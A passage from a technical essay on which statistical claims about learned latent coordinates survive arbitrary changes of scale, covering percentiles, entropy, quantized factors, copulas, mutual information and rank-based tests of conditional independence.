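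An example that Fisher takes from Roberts shows why the rule is needed. Three people in one group give ratings of 4, 4 and 4 on a five-point scale, and three in another give 5, 4 and 1. The group means are 4 and 3.33. If only the order of the ratings matters, one can rescore 5 as 200, 4 as 100 and 1 as 3. The means are then 100 and 101, so the second group now has the higher mean.

Stevens did not apply the rule strictly. He wrote that most scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal, and that taking means of them had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results.

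In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord attacked the rule with a story about football shirts, which Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) retell in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. A professor who sells shirt numbers is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway to test the accusation. The statistician is right to do so because the students are complaining about the printed numbers themselves, and replacing those with other labels would change what thec​omplaint is about.

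A laboratory can do the same with a coordinate. "Encoder A gives Monday's pictures a higher average than Tuesday's" is a fact about encoder A that anyone with a copy of the encoder can check. It is also a claim about disc size only if no equally good encoder could reverse the order of the two averages.

Velleman and Wilkinson also argue that scale type is not a fixed property of data. In their example, the organizers of a reception gave guests raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest used the winning number as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, and as a count when she remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room. Another guest, with ticket 56, used only the order of the numbers when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win.

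The example is sound and consistent with invariance. The guests could count and order people by ticket number because they knew how the organizers had handed out the tickets. Without that knowledge, any renumbering would have worked equally well for the raffle, and the guests could have inferred nothing about attendance from "126". Added information reduces the set of admissible maps, and for a latent coordinate the analyst has to say what that information is.

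John Tukey, whom Velleman and Wilkinson cite, raises a more serious objection. If an instrument has small calibration errors that vary along its range, its scale is no longer truly interval, but treating its readings as merely ordinal would discard most of their information. However, an admissible class need not be one of Stevens's four. Suppose an analyst can defend assuming that the slope of φ varies by at most a factor of two between the values 3 and 10. In laboratory A's units, image 4 is 1 from image 3 and 6 from image 5. If the smallest slope is m, the first distance becomes at most 2m and the second at least 6m, so image 4 remains closer to image 3 under every map in this class. Tukey's objection applies where there is evidence that the distortion is mild. Elementwise identifiability theorems don't limit how strongly φ may bend, so any limit must come from elsewhere.

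Hand traces much of the quarrel to a confusion between calculating a statistic and interpreting it. Anyone can average any list of numbers. Following Ernest Adams and colleagues, Hand tests statements rather than statistics for invariance. Increasing maps can reverse many comparisons of means, but they cannot reverse the claim that images 1 and 2 have a lower mean than images 4 and 5, because both images in the first pair have lower values than both in the second. A ban on means would rule out this claim along with the unsound ones.

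A statistical test can likewise be valid without answering the intended question. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, points out that statistical analyses rarely assume a level of measurement. Their assumptions concern matters such as how errors are distributed. Tests on laboratory A's and laboratory B's numbers could both meet their assumptions and still reach opposite conclusions, because they compare means on different scales.

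Hand also distinguishes theories of measurement that give the same number different meanings. In the representational theory, numbers stand for relations between objects, and statements about them must still hold under any other set of numbers that represents those relations equally well. In the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, so there is no alternative set of numbers to consider. Under this theory, ten reference rocks, ranked by which scratches which and numbered 1 to 10, can define a hardness scale, and other researchers who use the same rocks can reproduce an average on it.

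Hand thinks the operational theory suits latent variables, which he regards as defined by their relationships to the observed ones. For a coordinate known only up to an elementwise map, those relationships do not determine its values, since laboratories A and B explain the same pictures equally well with different values. An operational definition would have to specify one fitted encoder. Averages of its output would then be reproducible, but specific to that encoder's scale.

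Velleman and Wilkinson disagree with Hand about practice less than the titles of their papers suggest. They want analysts to be free to look for any pattern, and Hand agrees when the aim is to find hypotheses. He adds that a pattern found under only one arbitrary choice of numbers is unlikely to be of empirical interest. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend checking afterwards whether the scale that a conclusion requires is reasonable for the data. This is close to the test above, applied at the end of an analysis instead of the beginning.

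Invariance limits claims about the latent quantity but does not forbid any calculation. An analyst may average a coordinate, feed the result into a program, and judge the program by how accurately it predicts sales, because sales are observed numbers with their own scale.

### Invariant but uninformative

A statement can pass the test without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 if two latent points are the same and 1 if they differ. Every invertible map preserves this distance, but it "reveals little about latent similarities". Among the five disc pictures, every pair is at distance 1, so image 4 is as far from image 3 as from image 5. Syrota and colleagues propose measuring distances along the surface of possible pictures instead, which requires a way to measure distance between pictures.

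Starting from the intended use helps avoid collecting trivial invariants. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) study models that agents use to predict the effects of their actions. They conclude that the right target is the weakest equivalence that still preserves the intended prediction, intervention or decision. For example, a program that sorts the disc pictures from smallest to largest needs only their order and which end is smallest. Predicting how much ink each disc will take requires a coordinate proportional to area, and the ink used by one disc of known value.

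## Reading a single coordinate

If we know the order of the disc pictures and which end is smallest, we can sort them, find the median picture, pick out the largest tenth and divide the pictures into level sets.

### Level sets

A level set of a coordinate contains all observations with the same value of that coordinate. One level set of the size coordinate contains every disc of radius 3, whatever its shade. Laboratory A labels this set 3 and laboratory B labels it 1.10, but both put the same pictures in it. Because φ is invertible, φ(z) = φ(z′) exactly when z = z′, so both laboratories divide the pictures into the same groups. If φ is monotone, it also preserves or reverses the order of the groups.

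Such a coordinate is like a contour map without the heights. Every line is in the right place, but the map doesn't show how much the height changes between lines or which way is uphill.

Exact ties are rare in a sample from a continuous distribution, so analysts usually work with bands of values. Suppose A and B each cut their coordinate into bands one unit wide, starting at image 1. Images 1 and 2 then fall in different bands for A but in the same band for B. If they use images as the edges instead, such as a band from image 2 to image 4, A and B put the same images in each band. A can therefore tell B where a threshold lies by sending the image at the threshold, but not by sending the coordinate value.

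### Orientation and percentiles

Two reference pictures fix the orientation. The analyst picks a visibly small disc and a visibly large one, and multiplies the coordinate by −1 if the encoder gives the small disc the higher value. The two should be far apart in rank, because errors in a fitted encoder could swap close neighbours. If a second pair, used as a check, implies the opposite orientation, the coordinate is not monotonic in size, and either the fit is faulty or the support has a gap. When nobody knows the true order, laboratories can agree on a convention, such as making the coordinate increase from image 1 to image 5.

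The analyst then replaces each value z by its percentile in a reference population, F(z) = P(Z ≤ z), where Z is the coordinate of a randomly chosen member. For an increasing φ,

P(φ(Z) ≤ φ(z)) = P(Z ≤ z)

because φ(Z) ≤ φ(z) exactly when Z ≤ z. Both laboratories thus get the same percentile for every picture without ever agreeing on a scale. A decreasing φ turns F into 1 − F, provided ties have probability zero.

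The same picture is at the 90th percentile in both laboratories, although its coordinate value differs. The top tenth also contains the same pictures in both. If the coordinate's orientation is unknown, we can say only that a picture is in the top or bottom tenth.

In a small sample, some percentiles fall between observations, as the median does when the number of pictures is even. Stevens considered the usual remedy, linear interpolation, "wholly out of bounds" for an ordinal scale because it assumes the scale is linear, which is in question. Naming the two pictures on either side avoids the problem.

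A percentile also depends on who else is in the population. The table gives the percentiles of two discs in three populations, each with its radii spread evenly over a range:

| Range of radii in the population | Disc of radius 4 | Disc of radius 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 40th | 50th |
| 0 to 5 | 80th | 100th |
| 3 to 8 | 20th | 40th |

The first disc moved from the 20th percentile to the 80th, although neither the discs nor the encoder changed. The order of the two discs is the same in every row, but the difference between them is 10 points in the first row and 20 in the others. A difference in percentiles is the share of the population that lies between two observations, so it does not measure how much larger one disc is.

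A complete statement of a percentile therefore includes the population, as in "Among the 1,000 pictures drawn on Monday, image 4 is at the 40th percentile of size, counted from the small end." If those pictures are a random sample from a larger population, the percentile has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 pictures, it would be about 5 percentage points.

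### What changes with the scale

Suppose a third laboratory, C, uses the coordinate −1/z. This function increases on the positive numbers, so C ranks the pictures as A and B do. Its values for the five images are −1, −0.5, −0.33, −0.25 and −0.1. Most of the usual summaries differ between the three laboratories:

| Quantity | A: z | B: log z | C: −1/z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with value zero | None | Image 1 | None |
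| Image 5's value divided by image 4's | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Distance from image 1 to image 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Distance from image 4 to image 5 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Position of the mean | At image 4 | Just below image 3 | Between images 2 and 3 |
| Variance | 10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Skewness | 1.14 | 0.18 | −0.90 |
| Image furthest from the mean | Image 5, by 1.9 standard deviations | Image 5, by 1.6 | Image 1, by 1.8 |

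Adding a constant moves the zero point, so a value of zero does not mean that anything is absent, and ratios between values change. Multiplying by a constant changes the unit and can give the coordinate any positive variance. Since each coordinate has its own unit, a higher variance for size than for shade does not show that size varies more.

The other differences arise because φ need not be affine. Images 4 and 5 are further apart than images 1 and 2 in A's and B's coordinates, but closer together in C's. The mean, the skewness and the distance of an outlier from the rest all depend on this spacing. Laboratory A would identify image 5 as the outlier, while C would identify image 1. If the guarantee restricts φ to affine maps, skewness and distances in standard deviations are preserved up to sign.

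### The shape of a histogram

If a coordinate's density is smooth and positive on an interval, and any smooth monotone change of scale is possible, the analyst can choose the number of peaks by changing the scale, so two peaks in a histogram don't show that there are two kinds of disc.

The first step is to replace each value by its percentile. For any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Z) ≤ u) = P(Z ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u

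so the percentiles are spread evenly and their histogram is flat. The second step maps the flat distribution to any other. If G is the cumulative distribution function of the desired distribution, G⁻¹(F(Z)) has exactly that distribution. For a histogram with k peaks, one can choose the density

g(w) = 1 − 0.9 cos(2πkw), for w between 0 and 1

for which G(w) = w − 0.9 sin(2πkw)/(2πk). Both steps are smooth and increasing, so the combined map G⁻¹∘F is an admissible change of scale.

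With k = 1, the density has one peak, at the median picture, where it is 1.9. With k = 2, the density has peaks at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the median picture is at the lowest point between them, where the density is 0.1. The pictures and their order are the same in both cases.

Training can also impose a shape on a coordinate's histogram. A variational autoencoder's objective includes a term that pulls each coordinate towards a normal distribution. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* points out that this term affects only the scale. A bell-shaped histogram from such a model is therefore not evidence that the underlying quantity is normally distributed.

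The same freedom undermines a common way of detecting anomalies, which is to flag observations where the fitted density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a change of scale can give every observation any density one likes. For a single coordinate with density p, let s be the desired density at each point, continuous and never below some positive number. The map

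φ(z) = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt, taken from a fixed starting point up to z,

has slope p(z)/s(z). Dividing the old density by this slope gives s(z). One can therefore make the most ordinary pictures look the rarest, even with a perfect estimate of the density. Le Lan and Dinh note that the problem remains when each coordinate corresponds to a meaningful variable, because the map can act on one coordinate at a time.

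Rescaling does not change probabilities, such as the share of pictures with larger discs than image 4. But an extreme percentile is not evidence of an anomaly, since one picture in a hundred is always in the top hundredth. As Le Lan and Dinh explain, the ratio of two densities at the same observation also stays the same, because the slope of the rescaling cancels. To use such a ratio, an analyst has to specify a second distribution, in effect an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

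### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. For a continuous variable with density p it is h(Z) = −E[log p(Z)], where E denotes the average over the population. After a change of scale, the density at φ(z) is p(z)/|φ′(z)|. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives

h(φ(Z)) = h(Z) + E[log |φ′(Z)|]

Claude Shannon derived the corresponding formula for several variables in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He concluded that entropy measures randomness absolutely for discrete variables, but only relative to the coordinate system for continuous ones.

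Suppose the radii are spread evenly from 1 to 10 centimetres. Their entropy is ln 9, or 2.20 nats. The logarithm has slope 1/z, and the average of ln(1/z) is −1.56, so the entropy falls to 0.64 on the logarithmic scale. On the percentile scale it is 0. Measuring in millimetres adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the original entropy. With a suitable choice of unit, the entropy can take any value, including a negative one.

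Shannon also observed that some differences between entropies do not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates shifts both entropies by the same amount. One example is the entropy of size minus its average entropy once the shade is known. The entropy of size minus the entropy of shade does depend on the coordinates, because size and shade each have their own change of scale.

### Ties, gaps and jumps

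Some features of a distribution stay the same under every diffeomorphism. The simplest is a point mass, a single value shared by a positive fraction of the population. If 5% of the discs have exactly the same radius, every laboratory gives 5% of the pictures the same value, because these pictures belong to one level set. Percentiles then need a rule for ties. Adding half the tied share to the share below is consistent in either direction, because reversing the coordinate changes a percentile p to 1 − p.

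If the support has gaps, the number of separate pieces and the share of the population in each also stay the same, but the widths of the gaps can change, and so can the order of values across them.

The third feature is a jump in the density. Suppose the density of the radius is 0.15 between 0 and 4 and 0.05 between 4 and 12. A diffeomorphism divides the density on both sides of the jump by the same slope. The logarithm has slope 1/4 at radius 4, so the density of the log radius drops from 0.6 to 0.2 there. The drop is larger, but it still occurs at discs of radius 4 and is still by a factor of three. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* proves for any number of variables that a diffeomorphism neither creates nor removes a jump. The theorem covers only jumps that remain however the density is redefined on a set of probability zero.

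Converting a coordinate to percentiles removes both gaps in its values and jumps in its density. The cumulative distribution function F is flat across a gap, so the values on either side end up next to each other. The slope of F equals the density, so F has a kink at a jump that cancels the jump exactly. F is not a diffeomorphism in either case, which is why the argument about histograms requires a smooth, positive density on an interval. An analyst should therefore examine the raw coordinate before converting it to percentiles.

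Even then, a finite sample cannot establish a gap or a jump by itself. By the rank theorem, some smooth increasing map turns any list of distinct values into an evenly spaced one. Ties are an exception because the ranks show them. For gaps and jumps, the analyst needs a limit on how sharply φ can bend. If its slope varies by at most a factor of two, for example, a change of scale alone cannot produce a threefold drop in density.

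### Quantized factors

Jumps in the density can also help to find the coordinates in the first place. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* considers jumps that occur at the same value of one latent whatever the values of the others. In the disc example, the density might drop at radius 4 for every shade, and at one shade for every radius. In a plot of radius against shade, these jumps form a grid of straight lines parallel to the axes. The mixing function can bend the lines but cannot remove them, so the task is to find an encoder that makes them straight and parallel to the axes again.

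The theorem has four main conditions:

- The mixing function is a diffeomorphism.
- The support is connected.
- Every latent has at least one jump, and the density has no jumps outside the grid.
- For each latent, one of its lines (or surfaces, with more than two latents) crosses all the lines of the other latents, and these chosen lines meet at a single point.

The latents may be dependent, and no auxiliary variable is necessary. The proof first matches each line of the true grid with one line of the learned grid. It then shows that lines belonging to the same latent stay together, and finally that their order is either preserved or reversed. Counting how many thresholds T₁, T₂, … a value has reached gives its bin,

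Q(z; T) = the number of thresholds Tₖ with z ≥ Tₖ

and every encoder that straightens the grid puts each picture in the same bins, up to the order of the latents and the direction of each.

This guarantee is weaker than elementwise identifiability. Within a cell of the grid, the coordinates may still mix size with shade, so one cannot rank two pictures from the same bin. But the thresholds come from the distribution, so the number of pictures in each bin is informative. The entropy of the bins is also an invariant. Deciles, by contrast, have entropy ln 10 in every population, because each is defined to contain a tenth of the observations.

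Only data can show whether real latents have such jumps. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* suggests gravity as one cause, since people and objects mostly stand or lie and seldom lean at 45 degrees. It also reports sharp changes in density that form a grid in NASA's exoplanet data when planet radius is plotted against stellar magnitude, a measure of the star's brightness. Its experiments used only linear mixing. In one, where the two latents had a correlation of 0.61, the method recovered the grid from 50,000 samples, while linear ICA left the axes rotated and sheared.

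*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear mixing. A density estimated from finite data is smooth, so jumps appear as steep slopes, called cliffs. The training criterion, also named Cliff, has three parts. The first concentrates the steep slopes of each coordinate's density in a few places. The second keeps those places the same whatever the values of the other coordinates. The third pushes each coordinate's values towards an even spread, which prevents them from collapsing to a point.

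Cliff scored higher in these comparisons than methods that instead push the support towards a box shape. On synthetic data, the average correlation with the true latents, out of 100, was 94.1 for Cliff and 91.6 for the alternative. On images of two balls whose positions had built-in jumps, the rank correlation was 71.1 for Cliff and 60.5 for the alternative. On Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes, Cliff scored 80.3 for the degree to which each coordinate depends on a single factor, against 70.6 for a box-shape method and 69.7 for a model with neither criterion.

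These scores compare whole coordinates with the true factors, so they do not directly test whether the bins are correct. For Shapes3D, Barin Pacela and colleagues also chose the training settings by the score they report, which an analyst with unlabelled data could not compute because it requires the true factors. A cliff in a coordinate trained this way is weak evidence of a jump in the data, because the training criterion favours cliffs. A smooth change of scale can also imitate a cliff by squeezing together the values on one side of a threshold.

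## Measuring dependence between coordinates

An analyst may want to know whether larger discs tend to be darker. The answer involves two coordinates, each with its own unknown change of scale.

Dependence can arise even when a model assumes independent latents. In models with an auxiliary variable, such as the day, each latent depends on that variable. If the program draws large dark discs on Monday and small pale ones on Tuesday, size and shade depend on each other when the pictures from both days are pooled. A coordinate can also depend on a measurement from outside the model, such as a viewer's rating of each picture. In other models, the latents influence one another. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this influence to distinguish causal representation learning from ICA.

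If training pushed two coordinates towards independence, their independence shows that the training worked but is not evidence that the quantities they represent are unrelated.

### Independence and conditional independence

Size Z₁ and shade Z₂ are independent if, for all sets of values A and B,

P(Z₁ ∈ A, Z₂ ∈ B) = P(Z₁ ∈ A) P(Z₂ ∈ B)

Now replace them by φ₁(Z₁) and φ₂(Z₂), where both functions are invertible. The new size coordinate lies in A exactly when Z₁ lies in φ₁⁻¹(A), the set of old values that φ₁ sends into A. The same holds for shade, so

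P(φ₁(Z₁) ∈ A, φ₂(Z₂) ∈ B) = P(Z₁ ∈ φ₁⁻¹(A)) P(Z₂ ∈ φ₂⁻¹(B)) = P(φ₁(Z₁) ∈ A) P(φ₂(Z₂) ∈ B)

The new coordinates are therefore independent too. Running the argument backwards with the inverse functions shows that dependence also survives.

The change of scale also preserves conditional independence. Holding a third coordinate Z₃ at the value z selects the same pictures as holding φ₃(Z₃) at φ₃(z), because φ₃ is invertible. The argument above then applies within those pictures.

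Neither proof requires the functions to be continuous or monotone, so both conclusions hold even when a theorem allows the functions to relabel discrete levels arbitrarily or swap separate pieces of the support. The third coordinate can also be replaced by a block of coordinates known up to an invertible map.

The map must be invertible, however. Suppose Z, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables, with X = Z + e₁ and Y = Z + e₂. X and Y are independent given Z, but they remain dependent given only the sign of Z. When Z is positive, it still has a variance of 0.36, which gives X and Y a correlation of 0.27. Quantized factors have this drawback because the latent can still vary within each bin.

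### Copulas

Percentiles remove the effect of scale from a single coordinate, and they do the same for a pair. Let U and V be the percentiles of X and Y, written as fractions between 0 and 1. The copula is their joint distribution:

C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u, V ≤ v)

Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split into a copula and the separate distributions of its variables. Póczos, Ghahramani and Schneider (2012), in *Copula-based Kernel Dependency Measures*, state the theorem for any number of variables. For two, it is

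P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F and G are the cumulative distribution functions of X and Y. If both functions are continuous, only one copula satisfies this equation.

An increasing change of scale does not alter U or V, so it does not alter the copula C either. All the laboratories therefore obtain the same copula if they use the same population. If X and Y are independent, C(u, v) = uv, so 1% of the pictures are in the lowest tenth on both coordinates. If X and Y are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 3.2%, and it stays the same after any increasing change of scale.

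Ding and Li (2013), in *Copula Correlation*, observe that a symmetric measure of dependence unaffected by strictly monotone changes of scale can depend only on the copula. This is the two-variable counterpart of the theorem that only ranks remain. Measures that depend on the scale can therefore be repaired by applying them to the percentiles instead of the raw values.

### Mutual information

Mutual information compares the joint density of two variables with the density they would have if they were independent:

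I(X; Y) = E[log p(X, Y) / (p(X) p(Y))]

The mutual information between two variables is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise. For size and shade, it equals the entropy of size minus the average entropy of size once the shade is known. Shannon found that this difference does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Changing the scales to φ(X) and ψ(Y) divides the joint density by |φ′(x)| |ψ′(y)|, the density of X by |φ′(x)| and the density of Y by |ψ′(y)|. These factors cancel in the ratio of the joint density to the product of the two separate densities, so the ratio is the same as before for each picture, and so is the average of its logarithm.

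Ma and Sun (2008), in *Mutual information is copula entropy*, connect this with copulas. If c is the density of the copula, then p(x, y) = c(u, v) p(x) p(y), so the ratio is simply c(u, v). Therefore

I(X; Y) = ∫∫ c(u, v) log c(u, v) du dv

which is the entropy of the copula with its sign reversed. The joint entropy of X and Y is then the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y minus the mutual information, and a change of scale affects only the first two terms.

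The ratio for a single picture can also identify an unusual combination of values on any scale, which density alone cannot do. If larger discs tend to be darker, a large pale disc has a ratio below 1, even if many discs are as large and many are as pale. Czyż (2024), in *Invariance of the mutual information and the profile*, proves that the whole distribution of the ratio's logarithm is invariant, without assuming that the variables have densities.

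Mutual information between two blocks of variables, such as a ball's position and its colour, does not change when each block is put through its own invertible map, but it can change under a map that mixes the blocks. Conditional mutual information measures the dependence that remains between two variables once a third is known. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) shows that it is unchanged by separate changes of scale, but notes that it can change under a map that mixes one of the two variables with the third.

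### Correlation on different scales

Linear correlation depends on more than the copula, and changing a coordinate's scale can change even its sign. Suppose the five disc pictures have shade values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5. The correlation between size and shade is 0.45 with laboratory A's size coordinate, 0.14 with B's and −0.17 with C's. Image 5 is large and dark, and A's scale places it far from the others, so it dominates the correlation. On C's scale it is close to images 3 and 4, so the opposite trend among the first four images matters more.

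Two common measures avoid this by using only order. Spearman's coefficient is the linear correlation between percentiles, or between ranks in a sample. Kendall's coefficient is the share of picture pairs that the two coordinates rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the five pictures, Spearman's coefficient is 0 and Kendall's is −0.2 in every laboratory. The values differ because the two measures weigh the rankings differently, so an analyst should state which one was used.

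For a whole population, the effect of scale can be calculated exactly. Let X and Y be standard normal variables with correlation ρ. After both are mapped by exp(ax), their correlation is

(exp(a²ρ) − 1) / (exp(a²) − 1)

For the normal variables themselves, Spearman's coefficient is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), Kendall's is (2/π) arcsin(ρ) and the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). None of these three changes under the exponential. With ρ = 0.5, the values are:

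| Scale of both variables | Linear correlation | Spearman | Kendall | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.144 nats |
| exp(x) | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.144 nats |
| exp(2x) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.144 nats |

The Kendall coefficient is one third, so two thirds of all pairs of pictures are in the same order on both coordinates. An analyst who saw only the linear correlation on the last scale might still conclude that the variables are barely related.

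Calsaverini and Vicente (2009), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Statistical Dependence*, argue that when two variables have a normal copula with correlation ρ, no change of scale can raise the size of their correlation above |ρ|. Their argument assumes that normal variables have the least mutual information for a given correlation, which is not true in general. For example, two variables that are either both close to 0 or both close to 1, with equal probability, can have a correlation near 1 but only about 0.69 nats of mutual information.

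The conclusion that rescaling cannot strengthen the correlation ρ between jointly normal variables X and Y is still correct. Once standardized, the rescaled variables can be written as sums of normalized Hermite polynomials, Σ aₖhₖ(X) and Σ bₖhₖ(Y), with k starting at 1 and Σ aₖ² = Σ bₖ² = 1. The terms hⱼ(X) and hₖ(Y) are uncorrelated unless j = k, when their correlation is ρᵏ. The new correlation is therefore Σ aₖbₖρᵏ, and its size cannot exceed |ρ|.

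The copula also determines whether increasing changes of scale can reverse the sign of the correlation. By Hoeffding's formula, the covariance on any increasing scales φ and ψ is the integral of C(F(x), G(y)) − F(x)G(y) with respect to φ and ψ. If C(u, v) is at least uv everywhere, the covariance is nonnegative on all such scales. If C is above uv in some places and below it in others, the covariance can have either sign, depending on where the scales are steep.

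Rank correlations can miss a dependence altogether. Ding and Li give the example Y = cos(4πX), with X uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. X determines Y, so their mutual information is infinite. But Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both zero because Y rises and falls symmetrically. A rank correlation of zero therefore rules out an overall upward or downward trend of the kind it measures, but does not establish independence.

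### Reversed coordinates

If the orientation of a coordinate is unknown, X may be replaced by a decreasing function of itself. Its percentile U then becomes 1 − U, and the copula becomes

P(1 − U ≤ u, V ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v) − P(U < 1 − u, V ≤ v) = v − C(1 − u, v)

Reversing one coordinate gives a mirror image of the original copula. Every pair of pictures that was in the same order on both coordinates is now in opposite orders, and vice versa, so Kendall's coefficient changes sign. Spearman's does too, because it is the correlation between U and V, one of which is now reversed. Mutual information stays the same, since a mirror image has the same entropy. Kom Samo (2021), in *Inductive Mutual Information Estimation*, proves for any number of variables that applying a continuous one-to-one map to each, whether increasing or decreasing, leaves the entropy of the copula unchanged.

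The effects of the different classes of maps are:

| Change of scale | Linear correlation | Rank correlations | Mutual information and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Can change, even in sign | Same | Same |
| Decreasing for one coordinate, increasing for the other | Can change | Opposite sign | Same |
| Levels relabelled or pieces of the support exchanged | Can change | Can change | Same |

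If the orientation of two coordinates is unknown, an analyst can report the strength of their rank correlation but not its sign. If one variable is a rating or a date, its direction is known, and two reference pictures are enough to orient the other.

With three coordinates, the product of the signs of the three pairwise rank correlations can be determined even when no orientation is known. Suppose the correlation is positive between size and shade, positive between shade and height in the picture, and negative between size and height. The product is then negative, and it stays negative if any coordinate is reversed, because reversing a coordinate flips the two signs that involve it. No choice of orientations can therefore make all three correlations positive, though some choice could if the product were positive.

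### When a linear test misleads

Many tests of conditional independence use partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after a linear adjustment for a third. For X, Y and W it is

(r_XY − r_XW r_YW) / √((1 − r_XW²)(1 − r_YW²))

where r denotes the ordinary correlation of each pair. For jointly normal variables, the partial correlation is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given W.

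In the earlier example, X = Z + e₁ and Y = Z + e₂, where Z, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with Z. The formula gives (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0, which is correct.

Now suppose the coordinate is W = exp(Z). Its correlation with both X and Y is only 0.54, and the partial correlation becomes (0.5 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or about 0.29. X and Y are still independent given W, because W and Z determine each other. The adjustment fails because a linear function of W explains only 58% of the variance of Z. The remaining 42% still contributes to both X and Y, so they remain correlated after the adjustment.

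A larger sample makes the error look more statistically significant. The usual test compares √(n − 4) · ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) with 1.96, where n is the sample size and r is the partial correlation. With r = 0.29, the statistic is about 2.9 for 100 pictures and 9.4 for 1,000. The test would reject a true hypothesis with great confidence only because the encoder happened to use an exponential scale.

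### Normal scores

If the copula is Gaussian, meaning that it is the copula of a joint normal distribution, a simple conversion solves this problem. Replace each value by its percentile and then by the number with that percentile in a standard normal distribution:

h(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The results are called normal scores. In the example, the normal score of exp(Z) is Z itself, so the partial correlation returns to zero.

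Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, extend this idea to networks of many variables. They call a distribution nonparanormal if transforming each variable separately can make the variables jointly normal. When those transformations are monotone and differentiable, this is the same as having a Gaussian copula. Two variables are then independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix of the normal scores is zero. A network that links each pair with a nonzero entry therefore shows which pairs are dependent given the other variables.

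With many variables, the most extreme percentiles are too unreliable to use directly, because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 0 and 1 and turns small errors there into large ones. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman therefore raise percentiles below a lower cutoff to that cutoff, and lower those above an upper cutoff in the same way. For 1,000 observations, the cutoffs are about 1% and 99%.

They tested the method on simulated networks of 40 variables and compared it with the graphical lasso, a standard method that estimates a sparse network from ordinary covariances. Each method used the setting that gave the fewest errors against the true network. With 1,000 observations, the average numbers of wrongly added or missed links were:

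| Change of scale in the simulated data | Normal scores | Graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Power transformation | 0.62 | 7.86 |
| Normal cumulative distribution function | 0.15 | 10.97 |

Using normal scores thus made the results almost no worse when the original scale was suitable and prevented most of the errors when it was not. On real data from 118 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the two methods also produced different gene networks, but the true network is unknown.

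One can also recover the underlying correlation from ranks, without the scores, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2012) do in *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC*. For normal variables, the correlation is ρ = 2 sin(πρ_S/6), where ρ_S is Spearman's coefficient, or ρ = sin(πτ/2), where τ is Kendall's. In the earlier example, both formulas give 0.5 on all three scales. Liu, Han and colleagues prove that the estimated network converges at the best rate possible for exactly normal data, so not knowing the scales does not worsen the rate.

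Harris and Drton (2012), in *PC algorithm for Gaussian copula graphical models*, apply these rank estimates to the PC algorithm, which uses conditional independence tests to search for a graph of causes and effects. They prove that the rank version finds the correct class of graphs with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, if the copula is Gaussian, the graph is sparse enough and the nonzero partial correlations are not too small. They acknowledge that this last condition can be restrictive.

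Their simulations used up to 100 variables and 3,162 observations. On normal data, the rank version did only slightly worse than the version using ordinary correlations. When they changed the scale of each variable to follow a very heavy-tailed distribution, the ordinary version did about as badly as a method that always reports no links, while the rank version did much better. The heavy-tailed comparison is more relevant to latent coordinates because their scale is arbitrary.

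Normal scores do not help with every copula. They make each variable normal, but the variables need not be jointly normal. Suppose X = Z² + e₁ and Y = Z² + e₂, with Z, e₁ and e₂ as before. X and Y are again independent given Z. Neither X nor any monotone function of X is linearly correlated with Z, because Z and −Z have the same effect on X. Adjusting linearly for Z therefore removes none of the dependence between X and Y. Their partial correlation is 0.67 on the original scale and remains positive after conversion to normal scores.

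To test whether a pair of variables has a Gaussian copula, Calsaverini and Vicente suggest estimating ρ from Kendall's coefficient, calculating the mutual information that a Gaussian copula with this ρ would have, and comparing it with a direct estimate. A clear difference is evidence against a Gaussian copula, and because both quantities are invariant, the conclusion does not depend on the scale. For daily returns on 150 American stocks from 1990 to 2008, many pairs had more mutual information than a Gaussian copula with the same ρ would have.

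### Estimating dependence from a sample

An estimate of mutual information from a sample may depend on the scale, even though the population value does not. A widely used estimator, from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's *Estimating Mutual Information*, finds the distance from each picture to its k-th nearest neighbour in the two coordinates together, then counts how many pictures lie within that distance in each coordinate separately. The counts are close to k when the dependence is strong and much larger when it is weak. A change of scale can change which pictures are neighbours, and so change the estimate.

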